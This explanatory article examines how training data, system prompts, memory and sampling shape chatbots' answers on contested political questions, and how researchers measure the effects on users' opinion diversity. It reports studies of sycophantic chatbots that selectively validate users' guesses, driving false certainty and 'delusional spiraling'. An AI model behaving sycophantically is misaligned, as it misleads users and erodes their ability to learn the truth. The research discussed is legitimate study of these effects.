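# How training data and prompts change what language models answer, and the effect on diversity of opinion among users

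## What shapes a chatbot's answer, and how diversity of opinion is measured

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude let users converse with such a model, and people ask them about many subjects, including contested ones such as taxes, immigration and abortion. Two models can lean different ways on the same question, and one model can give the same person different answers on different days. Researchers study what causes this variation and how it affects the people who read the answers. Some worry that millions of users who consult a few similar models will come to think alike. Others expect chatbots that adapt to each user to push people's opinions further apart, or to make everyone more certain of what they already believed.

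The question "Do you believe in affirmative action?" illustrates why chatbots' answers vary. It comes from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave. Affirmative action means policies that favour under-represented groups in university admissions or hiring. Much of what determines a chatbot's answer happens long before anyone types the question.

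### What the model learns in training

Developers train a model in stages, each starting from the model that the previous stage produced. In pre-training, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of text, the corpus. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes this in unusual detail. The team trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual material.

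A corpus of that size contains thousands of passages about affirmative action, including court opinions, campaign speeches and forum arguments. Training on each passage adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the words that came next become a little more probable. The model ends up with probabilities for many possible continuations rather than a view on the policy, and the mix of text affects which continuations are more likely. The K2 Team chose their mix by the benchmark scores they expected it to produce. Those scores measure ability and have little to do with how evenly the text covers a political dispute. About 10 trillion of the tokens in their data are synthetic (generated by software), and much of this synthetic text is mathematics, code and worked reasoning.

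Many developers now add a phase called mid-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any phase between the first and last stages of training, usually one that mixes more specialised data with general data. The K2 Team used about 1.9 trillion tokens for it. The model is still trained to predict the next token, so mid-training influences opinions in the same way as pre-training.

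After these stages, a model mostly just continues text. Given the question about affirmative action, it might well produce the next question in an opinion survey. Post-training teaches it to reply. Developers first show it example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then have it produce answers, score them, and adjust the model towards those that scored well (reinforcement learning). A program can score answers to a mathematics problem, but not opinions on affirmative action. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for post-training in eight stages, therefore ends with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which shapes open-ended answers that no program can check. In the usual version, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. The model's answers therefore reflect both the raters' tastes and the company's instructions to them.

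Political balance is one trait companies train for in this way. Before the 2026 US midterm elections, Anthropic said that it rewards Claude for responses that reflect chosen values and traits, including treating different political viewpoints with equal depth. Companies also have to decide which questions deserve balance. Under OpenAI's rules, a model should generally give context on euthanasia without taking a stance, but should state clearly that slavery is wrong. OpenAI treats affirmative action as contested and lists two acceptable replies to a question about it. One disclaims any opinion and offers to present several perspectives. The other outlines the arguments of proponents and critics, then asks what the user thinks.

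Those replies are targets, and OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its models do not yet fully meet them, partly because training can teach unintended behaviour and can never cover every situation that comes up in real use.

### What the model reads before it answers

Training is over by the time the user types a question, but the prompt differs from one conversation to the next. "Prompt" here means everything the model reads before it answers: the user's question, the earlier conversation, stored memory, retrieved documents and the system prompt.

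The system prompt is a set of instructions that the company or an outside developer places before the conversation, and users usually do not see it. (OpenAI separates its own "system" messages from those of "developers" who build products on its models; here, "system prompt" covers both.) It can change an answer drastically. In OpenAI's example, a developer adds one line asking the model to answer from the point of view of someone who opposes affirmative action. When the user asks the same question as before, the correct answer now begins with "No" and goes on to call the policy contradictory. OpenAI allows this because it treats balance as a default that developers and users may override, and it acknowledges that the user may not know that anyone has done so. For ChatGPT itself, the company has promised never to intentionally compromise objectivity through system messages.

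Companies also revise their own system prompts while the model underneath stays the same. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), a documentation page, carries three dated versions for a single model:

- The version of 24 July deals with contested topics in general. It advises caution about sharing personal opinions and lets Claude decline to give a one-word answer.
- On 30 October Anthropic added rules about politicians and parties. Claude should describe a candidate without volunteering the arguments of critics or supporters, unless the user asks for a judgement.
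- On 9 November it added rules for helping people decide how to vote. Claude may name a candidate who fits the views a user has shared, but not a party.

Someone who asked about a candidate in September and again in late November therefore used the same trained model under different instructions. A researcher who uses the model through its programming interface may get none of these instructions. The published instructions may also be incomplete. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, asked another Claude model about a rule missing from its published prompt, and the model described further blocks of instructions for memory, past chats and web search. The evidence for these blocks is the model's own account of what it could read.

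Memory can add information about the user to the prompt. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the system can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. In a harmless example from the *Model Spec*, a user asks who is on the roster of the Giants, a name shared by teams in San Francisco, New York and Japan. Without other context, the model should ask which team the user means or cover them all, but if memory shows that the user is a San Francisco fan, it can just give that team's roster. For the question about affirmative action, the stored facts might include the user's job, ethnicity or political party. Such personalisation could change the answer's conclusion, or only its examples or tone.

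If the chatbot searches the web, the documents it finds are also added to the prompt. OpenAI's rules give instructions in retrieved text no authority, but the text's facts and arguments still influence the answer. The chatbot will tend to answer differently if it finds a court ruling than if it finds an opinion column. The chatbot's memory of a user can also influence its search query, so two users who ask the same question may get different documents.

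The user's wording also affects the answer. A user can ask for the model's view ("Do you believe in affirmative action?"), ask a question that assumes a view ("Why is affirmative action unfair?"), or ask for advocacy ("Write an argument against affirmative action"). Under OpenAI's rules, the model should generally write the requested argument. Earlier turns in the conversation affect the answer too, but when a ChatGPT conversation grows too long, the system cuts part of it, and the user may not know which part the model can still read.

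Chance comes last. The model gives every possible next token $w$ a score $z_w$, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(w) = \frac{e^{z_w/T}}{\sum_v e^{z_v/T}}$$

The model then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The temperature, $T$, controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token. Suppose the only possible openings are "Yes", with probability 0.6, and "No", with probability 0.4, at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "Yes" rises to about 0.69, and it approaches 1 as the temperature approaches zero. Because each token's probability depends on the text before it, one early draw can shift the whole answer.

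### Why one answer is not a stance

A screenshot of a chatbot answering "Yes" to affirmative action shows one sampled answer to one wording of the question, for one user, under one system prompt. A model's stance, the position for or against a policy that its answers express, can only be seen across many repetitions and wordings. Audits are studies that put a fixed set of questions to a model and score the answers, and much of their design is meant to separate the stance from other influences on the answers.

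Asking a model the same question repeatedly reduces the effect of chance on the estimate. If the true share of "Yes" is 60%, the standard error of an estimate from $n$ independent answers is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / n}$. That is about 15 percentage points for ten answers, which is too large to distinguish a 60–40 split from an even one, and about 5 points for a hundred. Setting the temperature to zero needs fewer answers because they hardly vary, but it would make this model always say "Yes" and hide how close the split was.

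Asking a question repeatedly does not remove the effect of its wording. One remedy is to ask the reverse question too. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs "Should men and women have the same rights?" with "Should men have more rights than women?", so that "yes" to each implies opposite stances. If a model says yes 70% of the time to "Should universities consider race in admissions?" and 60% of the time to "Should universities ignore race in admissions?", either question alone would suggest a clear position, but the two positions would conflict. Averaging the 70% who-should-consider answers with the 40% of answers that were no to ignoring race puts support for considering race at 55%. The two results together also show a general tendency to say yes.

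The other standard check is to reword a question without reversing its meaning. *PoliticsBench* (2026) paraphrases each scenario while keeping its actors, stakes and decisions, then calculates how much the model's score varies across the versions. Audits should also vary the answer format. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) combines five direct questions about a politician's post, on agreement and support for instance, with two open-ended tasks in which the model replies to the post or comments on it. Forced choices are easy to score but may miss what users see. Anthropic's system prompt, for example, lets Claude decline to give the one-word answers that a multiple-choice audit requires. Results can also depend on the order of the options or on who the user claims to be, so a good audit reports both the model's stance and how stable it is.

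### Measuring what happens to users

Even a perfect audit describes only the model. To find out how the answers affect people, researchers ask participants to rate a policy, usually before and after a conversation with a chatbot, and compare their ratings with those of people who had no such conversation. Five measures matter most.

The mean shift is the change in the average rating. It can be zero even when many people change their ratings, as when one party moves down a point and an equally large party moves up a point. The standard deviation, the usual measure of opinion diversity, captures how far ratings typically lie from the average. For $n$ people with ratings $x_i$ and average $\bar{x}$, it is $\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2}$. The partisan gap is the difference between the average ratings of two parties' supporters. Extremity is the distance between a person's rating and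 the midpoint of the scale. Certainty is how sure people say they are of their view. It needs its own question because someone can be sure that a policy deserves a 5 out of 10 or unsure that it deserves a 9.

"Polarisation" can refer to several of these. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) traces the distinction between dispersion (how spread out opinions are) and bimodality (whether they form two clumps) back to the 1990s. *SimPol* (2026) adds other senses, including the distance between groups and the agreement within each group, and notes that none of these senses implies the others.

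A small example shows how they differ. Eight people rate a policy from 0 to 10. The four supporters of party A answer 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the four supporters of party B answer 5, 6, 7 and 8. Later, all four supporters of party A answer 3.5 and all four supporters of party B answer 6.5.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Standard deviation | 1.87 | 1.50 |
| Partisan gap | 3.0 | 3.0 |
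| Average extremity | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| People within one point of the midpoint | 4 | 0 |
| Bimodality coefficient | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The standard deviation alone would suggest that opinions had become more alike. In one sense they have, because people now agree completely with their own side. But the two people from opposite parties who both gave a rating of 5 are now three points apart, and no one is left in the middle. Average extremity does not reflect this because the four people nearest the midpoint moved outwards by the same total amount as the other four moved inwards.

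The standard deviation fell only because disagreement within the parties disappeared. Its square, the variance, is the sum of the variance within the parties and the variance between them. These were 1.25 and 2.25 before, for a total of 3.5. Afterwards, the variance within the parties was zero and the variance between them was still 2.25. *The Wasserstein Bipolarization Index* (2024) objects in general to using variance to measure polarisation, because variance falls when people cluster more tightly within their camps, whereas a measure of two-camp division should rise. The bimodality coefficient in the table, $(\text{skewness}^2 + 1)/\text{kurtosis}$ in its large-sample form, does rise. It reaches its maximum of 1 only when everyone is at one of two points.

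The table doesn't include certainty because the ratings don't measure it. Suppose the eight people had kept their original answers but their average certainty had risen from 60 to 75 out of 100. Every row would stay the same, though these people might now be harder to persuade.

The evidence has to decide between three outcomes:

- Convergence: people across the whole population move closer together, so that the standard deviation and the partisan gap both shrink.
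- Separation: people move into distinct camps, either because the gap widens or because each side closes ranks while the gap remains. The eight people belong here, despite their lower standard deviation.
- Unchanged opinions held with more certainty: the ratings stay roughly where they were, and people become surer of them.

Researchers who record only the average rating cannot tell these apart. They would also need each person's party and certainty, and the full spread of ratings on both sides.

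## What mathematical models and simulations predict

Which of these outcomes is likely depends on how people change their minds when they read a chatbot's answer. Theorists assume a rule for this and work out what would happen to a population that followed it. Different rules lead to very different outcomes, so most of the disagreement is about which rule best matches what people do.

### Moving part of the way towards an answer

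The simplest rule is averaging, in which people who learn someone else's opinion move a fixed fraction of the distance towards it. Social scientists have used this rule since the 1950s, and it is often named after the statistician Morris DeGroot. As Flache, Mäs and colleagues explain in *Models of Social Influence* (2017), people who keep averaging one another's opinions end up in complete agreement, as long as everyone is connected to everyone else, directly or through intermediaries.

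Applied to a chatbot, the rule means that a user whose rating is $x$, and who gives weight $a$ to an answer $m$, moves to

$$x' = (1-a)x + am$$

The variance of the new ratings (the square of their standard deviation) is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(x') = (1-a)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x) + a^2\,\mathrm{Var}(m) + 2a(1-a)\,\mathrm{Cov}(x,m)$$

Here $\mathrm{Var}(m)$ measures how much the answers differ between users. The covariance $\mathrm{Cov}(x,m)$ is positive when users who rate a policy highly also tend to get answers that favour it.

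Suppose ratings on a scale from 0 to 10 have a standard deviation of 2.5, and every user moves a tenth of the way towards the answer ($a = 0.1$). Both numbers are illustrative.

| What users read | Standard deviation afterwards |
|---|---|
| The same answer for everyone | 2.25 |
| One of two chatbots, answering 4 and 8, at random | 2.26 |
| The same two chatbots, with users leaning towards the like-minded one (correlation 0.5) | 2.36 |
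| A chatbot that repeats each user's own rating | 2.50 |
| A chatbot that answers half as far again from the average as the user | 2.63 |

If everyone reads the same answer, the distance between any two users' opinions shrinks by a tenth. Whether that answer is 5 or 9 doesn't affect the spread, although a 9 would move the average further. Giving people one of two different answers at random offsets the narrowing only slightly. The answers 4 and 8 have a variance of 4, but the formula multiplies this by $a^2$, or 0.01, so it adds only 0.04 to the variance of opinions. Even when users lean towards the chatbot that shares their view, opinions end up closer together than they began.

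So disagreement among chatbots is not enough to make users' opinions more diverse. Under this rule, the new standard deviation of users' opinions cannot exceed $(1-a)$ times the old standard deviation plus $a$ times the standard deviation of the answers. To increase diversity, the answers would therefore have to vary more than users' opinions already do, and they would have to tend to reach users who already lean the same way. If answers were assigned at random, they would need a standard deviation of about 10.9 to make opinions more diverse, but the largest possible on this scale is 5.

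The last row of the table does produce more diversity. If the average is 5, a user at 7 gets an answer of 8 and moves to 7.1, while a user at 3 gets an answer of 2 and moves to 2.9. This chatbot takes each user's side and goes further than the user does, which is different from having a political lean of its own.

The partisan gap can widen while the overall standard deviation falls, the same kind of separation as in the earlier example of the eight people. Suppose one party's supporters average 4.5 and the other's average 7.5, and each party uses only the chatbot on its side, so the first reads answers at 4 and the second reads answers at 8. The gap widens from 3.0 to 3.1, but the overall standard deviation falls from 2.5 to about 2.38 because each party's members become more alike.

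Small effects can also build up. If users kept consulting the same chatbot and moved a tenth of the way toward its answer each time, seven answers would cut the standard deviation from 2.5 to about 1.2, and it would eventually approach zero. Real populations rarely agree so completely. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen therefore added stubbornness to the averaging rule, so that at every step people also give some weight to the opinion they started with. This preserves some of the initial disagreement without creating more. If that weight is a tenth, the standard deviation settles at about 1.3.

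### Ignoring an answer, or recoiling from it

Averaging assumes that everyone is willing to move towards the answer. Flache and colleagues describe two other families of rules that drop this assumption.

In one family of models, people are influenced only by opinions fairly close to their own. Suppose users ignore any answer more than three points from their own opinion, and a chatbot gives everyone the answer 5. A user at 3 moves to 3.2 and keeps approaching 5 with each further answer, while a user at 1 does not move. The two users start two points apart and end up almost four points apart, even though they read the same answer. Across a population, this can produce several separate clusters of opinion, although no one moves outside the original range.

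In the other family of models, people move away from opinions that are too far from their own. A user at 1 who reads an 8 and moves a tenth of the distance away from it ends up at 0.3. Here a single shared chatbot can drive people to both ends of the scale. *Polarization on Social Media* describes simulations in which shielding users from opinions unlike their own could raise or lower polarisation, depending on whether those opinions would have attracted or repelled them. If people recoil from opposing views, a personalised chatbot that gives each user answers close to their own views may limit polarisation.

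People's opinions can also move apart without anyone reacting against another person's views. In the simulations of *Differentiation without Distancing. Explaining Bi-Polarization of Opinions without Negative Influence*, each simulated person holds six arguments and picks up new ones from others. When people mostly talk to those who agree with them, they can give one another more reasons for the same side, and the group may split in two. A chatbot that gives a supporter of a policy three new reasons to support it could have the same effect, even if it never states an opinion more extreme than the user's. This could plausibly produce the result in the last row of the table.

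Simulations alone cannot show which rule is right. Flache and colleagues complained in 2017 that the field had too many theoretical models and too little evidence to choose between them. They added that a rule that fits one setting may fail in another.

### When the answers travel from person to person

People also pass on opinions they have picked up. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) extends the Friedkin–Johnsen rule to a social network on which an AI system edits people's posts. In the simplest version, each edit moves the opinion in a post a fraction $p$ of the way towards a point that the AI treats as neutral. This has the same effect as giving everyone an extra neighbour in the network whose opinion is fixed at that point.

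If readers move towards the edited post, their own next post starts from a slightly different opinion, and the AI edits that one too. When everyone gives the same weight $\lambda$ to their original opinion, and influence between people is balanced, the average opinion in the long run shifts by

$$\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda + (1-\lambda)p}$$

times the average shift that one round of edits would cause. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $p = 0.1$, that is about 4.7 times. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it is only about 0.9 times, so a stubborn enough population does not amplify the bias at all.

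The team also ran simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users. They estimated the editing rule from how Google's Gemma 3 model had changed human-written posts. When 60% of users let the model edit their posts on abortion, the average opinion moved by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The shift was largest where the population was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the smaller side.

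These results concern average opinion rather than diversity of opinion, and the tool studied rewrites posts, unlike a chatbot that answers questions. But they suggest that an experiment with isolated users could miss much of the eventual shift in average opinion.

### Evidence that depends on the user's guess

Averaging also leaves out certainty, which can rise while ratings stay the same. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) therefore models the user instead as an ideal Bayesian, who gives each hypothesis a probability and revises it correctly when evidence arrives. The chatbot is sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with or validate the user more than the evidence warrants.

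An exchange goes as follows:

- The user starts with a probability $p(h)$ for each hypothesis $h$.
- The user states one hypothesis, $h^*$, picking each as often as they believe it. Someone who gives hypothesis A a probability of 0.6 says "A" 60% of the time.
- The chatbot replies with an example, $d$, of the kind that would turn up if $h^*$ were true.
- The user takes the example for independent evidence about the world and updates.

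The user's mistake is in the last step, because the example depended on what they had just said. To find the average belief afterwards, Batista and Griffiths multiply the user's updated belief after each example by how often that example appears:

$$\mathbb{E}[p(h \mid d)] = \sum_d \frac{p(d \mid h)\,p(h)}{\sum_{h'} p(d \mid h')\,p(h')} \times \sum_{h^*} p(d \mid h^*)\,p(h^*) = \sum_d p(d \mid h)\,p(h) = p(h)$$

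The fraction is Bayes' rule. Its denominator is how often the user expected to see $d$, and the sum to its right is how often the chatbot produces $d$. These are equal because the chatbot picks examples from the user's own hypotheses in proportion to how strongly the user believes each one. They cancel, so the average belief is unchanged.

In a simple case, many users all give hypothesis A a probability of 0.6 and hypothesis B 0.4. An example points to either A or B, and two times in three it points to the hypothesis that produced it. An example that points to A raises a user's belief in A to 0.75, and one that points to B lowers it to about 0.43.

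| What the user said | Share of users | Average belief in what they said, before | Average belief in what they said, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.60 | 0.643 |
| B | 40% | 0.40 | 0.464 |

Both groups have become more confident in what they happened to say. Those who said B now give A an average probability of 0.536, and the average across all users is still $0.6 \times 0.643 + 0.4 \times 0.536 = 0.60$. If the chatbot had instead taken its examples from the world, and A were true, average belief in A would have risen to 0.643 in both groups.

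The users' beliefs become more diverse, though the average doesn't show it. All the users start with the same belief, so the standard deviation is zero. After one example, 53% of them are at 0.75 and 47% are at 0.43, which raises the standard deviation to 0.16.

In the long run, 60% of users become almost certain of A and 40% almost certain of B. In twelve rounds, someone who keeps saying A might see eight examples for A and four for B, which raises their belief in A from 0.60 to 0.96. Someone who keeps saying B would typically reach a belief of 0.91 in B. The average belief in A is still 0.60, and no one has learned which is true. The long-run split is the same if users choose again between A and B each round according to their updated beliefs.

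This is separation with more certainty, and it can happen without any bias or wishful thinking on the user's part. But it depends on users saying B 40% of the time when they think A more likely. If they always named the likelier hypothesis, all of them would say A at first, and the average belief in A would rise to 0.643 whether or not A was true. The same sycophantic chatbot would then at first move the population together towards its prior majority view. How people phrase their doubts to a chatbot could therefore matter a good deal.

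Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, let the chatbot be sycophantic only some of the time and otherwise pick a true fact at random. They simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of something false. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. The rate was clearly higher when 10% of responses were sycophantic, and it reached half when every response was. At 80%, users split into two camps, some quickly becoming sure of the truth and others of the falsehood.

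Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies:

- A truthful chatbot, which may choose which facts to mention but can't make any up, led fewer users astray. It still misled more of them than an impartial chatbot did, because a one-sided selection of true facts can support a false belief.
- Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped. When sycophancy was very frequent, these users noticed and stopped trusting the chatbot. Moderate sycophancy was harder to spot and still misled some of them.

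Restricting the sycophant to true statements and warning the user did not remove the problem, even together. The truthful sycophant did more harm to a warned user than the one that made things up, probably because selective facts leave fewer statistical traces. The exact rates depend on parameters that the researchers picked as plausible, so the comparisons between conditions are more informative than the rates themselves.

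### A test with a number puzzle

Batista and Griffiths also tested their theory on 557 people, using a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to work out the rule behind them. The rule was only that all three numbers must be even, though a natural guess is that they go up by two. In each of three rounds, participants stated their guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. After each of the first two rounds, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence.

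The researchers divided participants among five versions of the chatbot.

| How the chatbot behaved | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Showed random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% |
| Chose sequences that broke the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Flattered the participant, with no instruction about sequences | 11.8% |
| Chose sequences that fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| Default behaviour, with no instruction about sequences | 5.9% |

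People who saw random examples found the rule five times as often as those with the default chatbot, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Batista and Griffiths had also predicted a difference between people shown sequences that fitted their guess and people shown sequences that broke it, but that difference was not statistically significant. People with the default chatbot did worse than those shown sequences that broke their guess, but the difference was only just significant, on a one-sided test ($p = 0.043$). The flattered group did at least as well as the default group, which fits the theory's emphasis on the choice of examples rather than on praise, but the researchers report no direct test of that comparison.

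Confidence changed as the theory predicts. From the first round to the last, it rose by 9.5 points among people who saw only sequences that fit their guesses and by 5.4 points among those who used the default chatbot. These two increases did not differ significantly. Confidence fell by 20.6 points when the chatbot contradicted people's guesses and by 56.8 points when the sequences were random.

Most of the difference therefore comes from people in the random group discovering that they were wrong. The default chatbot raised confidence only slightly. Mainly, it didn't show people the examples that would have made them doubt a mistaken belief, so they stayed sure of it.

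Dropouts complicate the comparison. In the random group, 16.1% of participants gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those who saw only fitting sequences. Perhaps the people most frustrated by the random sequences gave up. Dropouts are unlikely to explain the main result, though. Even if a fifth of the random group had left without a final guess, and none of them would have found the rule, the group's success rate would still be about 24%.

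The experiment supports the claim about individual certainty better than the claim about populations, because Batista and Griffiths did not report whether participants' guesses became more or less varied. A number puzzle also has a right answer and low stakes, whereas people bring much firmer beliefs to political questions, which other researchers have studied in separate experiments. Predictions about diversity need testing. In a survey for *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 82.3% of experts predicted that advice from a sycophantic chatbot would make people's choices diverge, but in that paper's experiment the choices converged.

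### Simulated discussions

Most of these models leave out people other than the user. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) adds them to equations for a user and a sycophantic chatbot, but it still represents people as numbers, so it can't show how they would react to the wording of an argument. Some researchers therefore have a language model play each person. They give each simulated person a profile, with details such as age, religion and political leaning, and let them discuss a topic.

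*Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which users read a post in favour of remote work, which they opposed. On a scale from −1 to 1, their opinions moved an average of 0.23 towards the writer's. When the post also included a sentence dismissing anyone who disagreed, the movement fell to 0.06. The standard averaging formula would predict the same movement for both posts, because they express the same stance.

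Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, used the method to study chatbots in groups. Their simulated people discussed 50 controversial statements, such as that parents should have the right to genetically modify their unborn children. Over seven rounds, each person exchanged a rating from 1 to 5 and a short explanation with another person and, in most conditions, with a chatbot. They could remember their last four interactions. Some groups had four very similar people, and others had seven more varied ones. Grisold and Schneider report 50,000 group discussions in total, but the conditions they list multiply to 150,000, so 50,000 may be the number for each of the three language models they used.

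They varied the chatbot's agreeableness by telling it to agree with the user, disagree or stay neutral. They varied its personalisation by giving it no information about the user, the user's profile, or the user's answer to the statement. For each combination, they compared the group's final average rating with that of the same kind of group without a chatbot, and averaged the absolute differences.

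In the varied groups, a neutral chatbot that knew nothing about the user made a difference of 0.069 points, compared with 0.123 points for one that disagreed and 0.211 points for one that disagreed and knew the user's profile. The profile also significantly increased the effect of a chatbot that agreed. Knowing only the user's answer had much less effect. A disagreeing chatbot with that information made a difference of 0.098 points, less than one that knew nothing about the user. Personalising a neutral chatbot had little effect.

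Disagreement moved groups more than agreement did. This may be partly because someone who already strongly agrees can't move any higher on the rating scale.

The type of group made the most difference to the neutral chatbot, whose effect rose from 0.069 points in varied groups to 0.123 in like-minded ones. Grisold and Schneider suggest that similar people push one another towards more extreme views and that a neutral chatbot interrupts this. They add that regulators could require a "be neutral" instruction in system prompts to counter extremism, though this would somewhat reduce the diversity of views.

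Their measure can't establish that, because it records how far the average moved but not in which direction. It also misses opposite movements that cancel out in the average. Chance can inflate it, because two runs of the same discussion would rarely end on exactly the same average, so some of the smallest differences may be noise. Even the largest difference is about a fifth of a point on a five-point scale.

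### Why simulated people yield hypotheses

A deeper problem is that simulated people change their minds in whatever way the language model has learned to portray. The earlier theoretical results all depend on whether people move towards an answer, ignore it or move away from it. A simulation also relies on a rule for this, but nobody has stated it.

The answer also varies between models. In simulations by Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues, users who read a message from the opposite side moved further towards their own side 27% of the time when DeepSeek's model played them, and 40% of the time when OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini did. This reaction can make a shared message polarise users. DeepSeek's model and GPT-4.1-mini also drifted slightly in opposite directions along the scale, whatever the message.

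Simulated people's opinions can become more alike even when they don't talk to anyone. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, gave 25 simulated people roles such as nurse or shop owner and opinions spread evenly around neutral. In one condition, each saw only their own earlier statements for ten rounds. The variance of their opinions fell by 44% on average, with almost all of the drop between the first and second rounds. In groups, it fell by 70% to 86%, depending on who could read whom. Without the solitary condition, researchers would have attributed the whole drop in groups to conversation.

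In 53 of the 108 group runs, all the models that still took a side ended up on the same one, and the groups became more extreme on average. People who averaged their opinions would have settled on a compromise instead. Fadel and colleagues used small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently. They state that their findings concern prompted language models, not people.

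Grisold and Schneider partly guard against such drift by comparing each simulation with one that has no chatbot. This removes changes that would have happened without the chatbot, but not errors caused by simulated people responding to it unrealistically. Results from their three language models were fairly similar on which kinds of chatbot had the most influence, with correlations from 0.65 to 0.96 across conditions. They were less similar on which statements a chatbot would shift opinion about, with correlations of only 0.30 to 0.38.

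They therefore present their results as seven hypotheses for experiments with people. One is that a chatbot that knows a user's profile will change the user's view more by arguing against it than by agreeing with it. Another is that a chatbot has more influence on groups whose members already think alike than on groups whose members don't. Researchers could test the second by giving the same chatbot to real groups of both kinds.

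## Tracing answers back to the training data

Chatbots' answers may vary enough to make users' opinions more diverse, but that depends partly on whether the models learned from different text. Companies rarely disclose what they train their models on, so much of the research uses open models whose training text anyone can download and search.

### Counting political text

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) compares the political content of training corpora with the answers of the models trained on them. It studies three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, chosen because their training data do not overlap. OLMo 3's post-training data are public too.

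The team took a random sample of documents from each large corpus, leaving out code, mathematics and non-English text. Two language models then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. "Neutral" covers sports reports as well as political text that takes no clear side.

| Training data | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pre-training, OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
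| Dolmino 3 | Mid-training, OLMo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pre-training, Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pre-training, Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | Post-training, OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preferred and rejected answers | Post-training, OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

The post-training data are the most lopsided but contain less political content. About 2.5% of their documents lean left or right, compared with an average of 5.4% in the earlier corpora. A sample of about 145,000 documents contained 3,289 left-leaning and 523 right-leaning ones, which gives the ratio of 6.28. Several of the common topics in that sample have keywords such as "stereotypes", "harmful" and "inclusive", so some of these documents are probably examples of how to handle offensive requests.

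The labels contain errors. On news articles that people had already rated, the two models found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, which suggests that the true left-to-right ratios are higher. But about 95% of the documents are neutral, so mislabeling even a small share of them as left- or right-leaning could distort the counts in either direction. In a separate check of the documents' sources, 80% to 86% of those from 94 popular US outlets came from left-leaning ones. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because 74 of the 94 outlets (79%) lean left.

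### Comparing the corpora with the answers

Next, Ceron and colleagues scored each corpus on eight policy issues, such as migration, welfare and environmental protection. Another language model judged whether each document supported or opposed the policy. If $S$ documents support it and $O$ oppose it, the corpus's stance is

$$\frac{S-O}{S+O}$$

In RefinedWeb, 839 documents supported stronger environmental protection and 217 opposed it, giving a stance score of 0.59. The score for law and order was −0.13.

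To measure the models' stances, the team used 239 statements from websites that help voters in seven European countries choose a party. One is a proposal for free childcare for at least three days a week. Each statement came in six forms, including a negation and a reversal, and the team combined each form with 12 sets of instructions, making 72 versions of every statement. Each model answered every version 30 times at a temperature of 1, which produced more than half a million answers per model.

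The correlation across issues between a model's stances and those in its training data averaged 0.88, where 1 is a perfect correlation. For OLMo 3, it ranged from 0.91 to 0.96, depending on the stage of training. For Pythia, it was 0.66 and not statistically significant, which the team attributes to Pythia's many invalid answers.

The evidence that models repeat the politics of their training data is much weaker than it seems from the average correlation of 0.88. Each correlation is calculated from only eight points, one per issue. Falcon 2's correlation is also 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.98. Five of the seven correlations in the average come from versions of the same model, OLMo 3.

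The choice of issues also raises the correlation. Supporting the policy counts as left-wing on four of the issues and right-wing on the other four, so a corpus and a model that both lean left will tend to have high scores on the same four issues and low scores on the rest. Based on the published counts for RefinedWeb, a hypothetical model that took equally strong left-wing positions on all eight issues would have a correlation of 0.91 with that corpus, slightly higher than Falcon 2's.

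Nor does the result show that each model follows its own corpus in particular, because the corpora are so alike. The stances of the four corpora used before post-training have an average correlation of 0.96 with one another. If a model has a correlation of $r_1$ with one corpus, and that corpus has a correlation of $r_2$ with another, the model's correlation with the second corpus must lie within

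$$r_1 r_2 \pm \sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}$$

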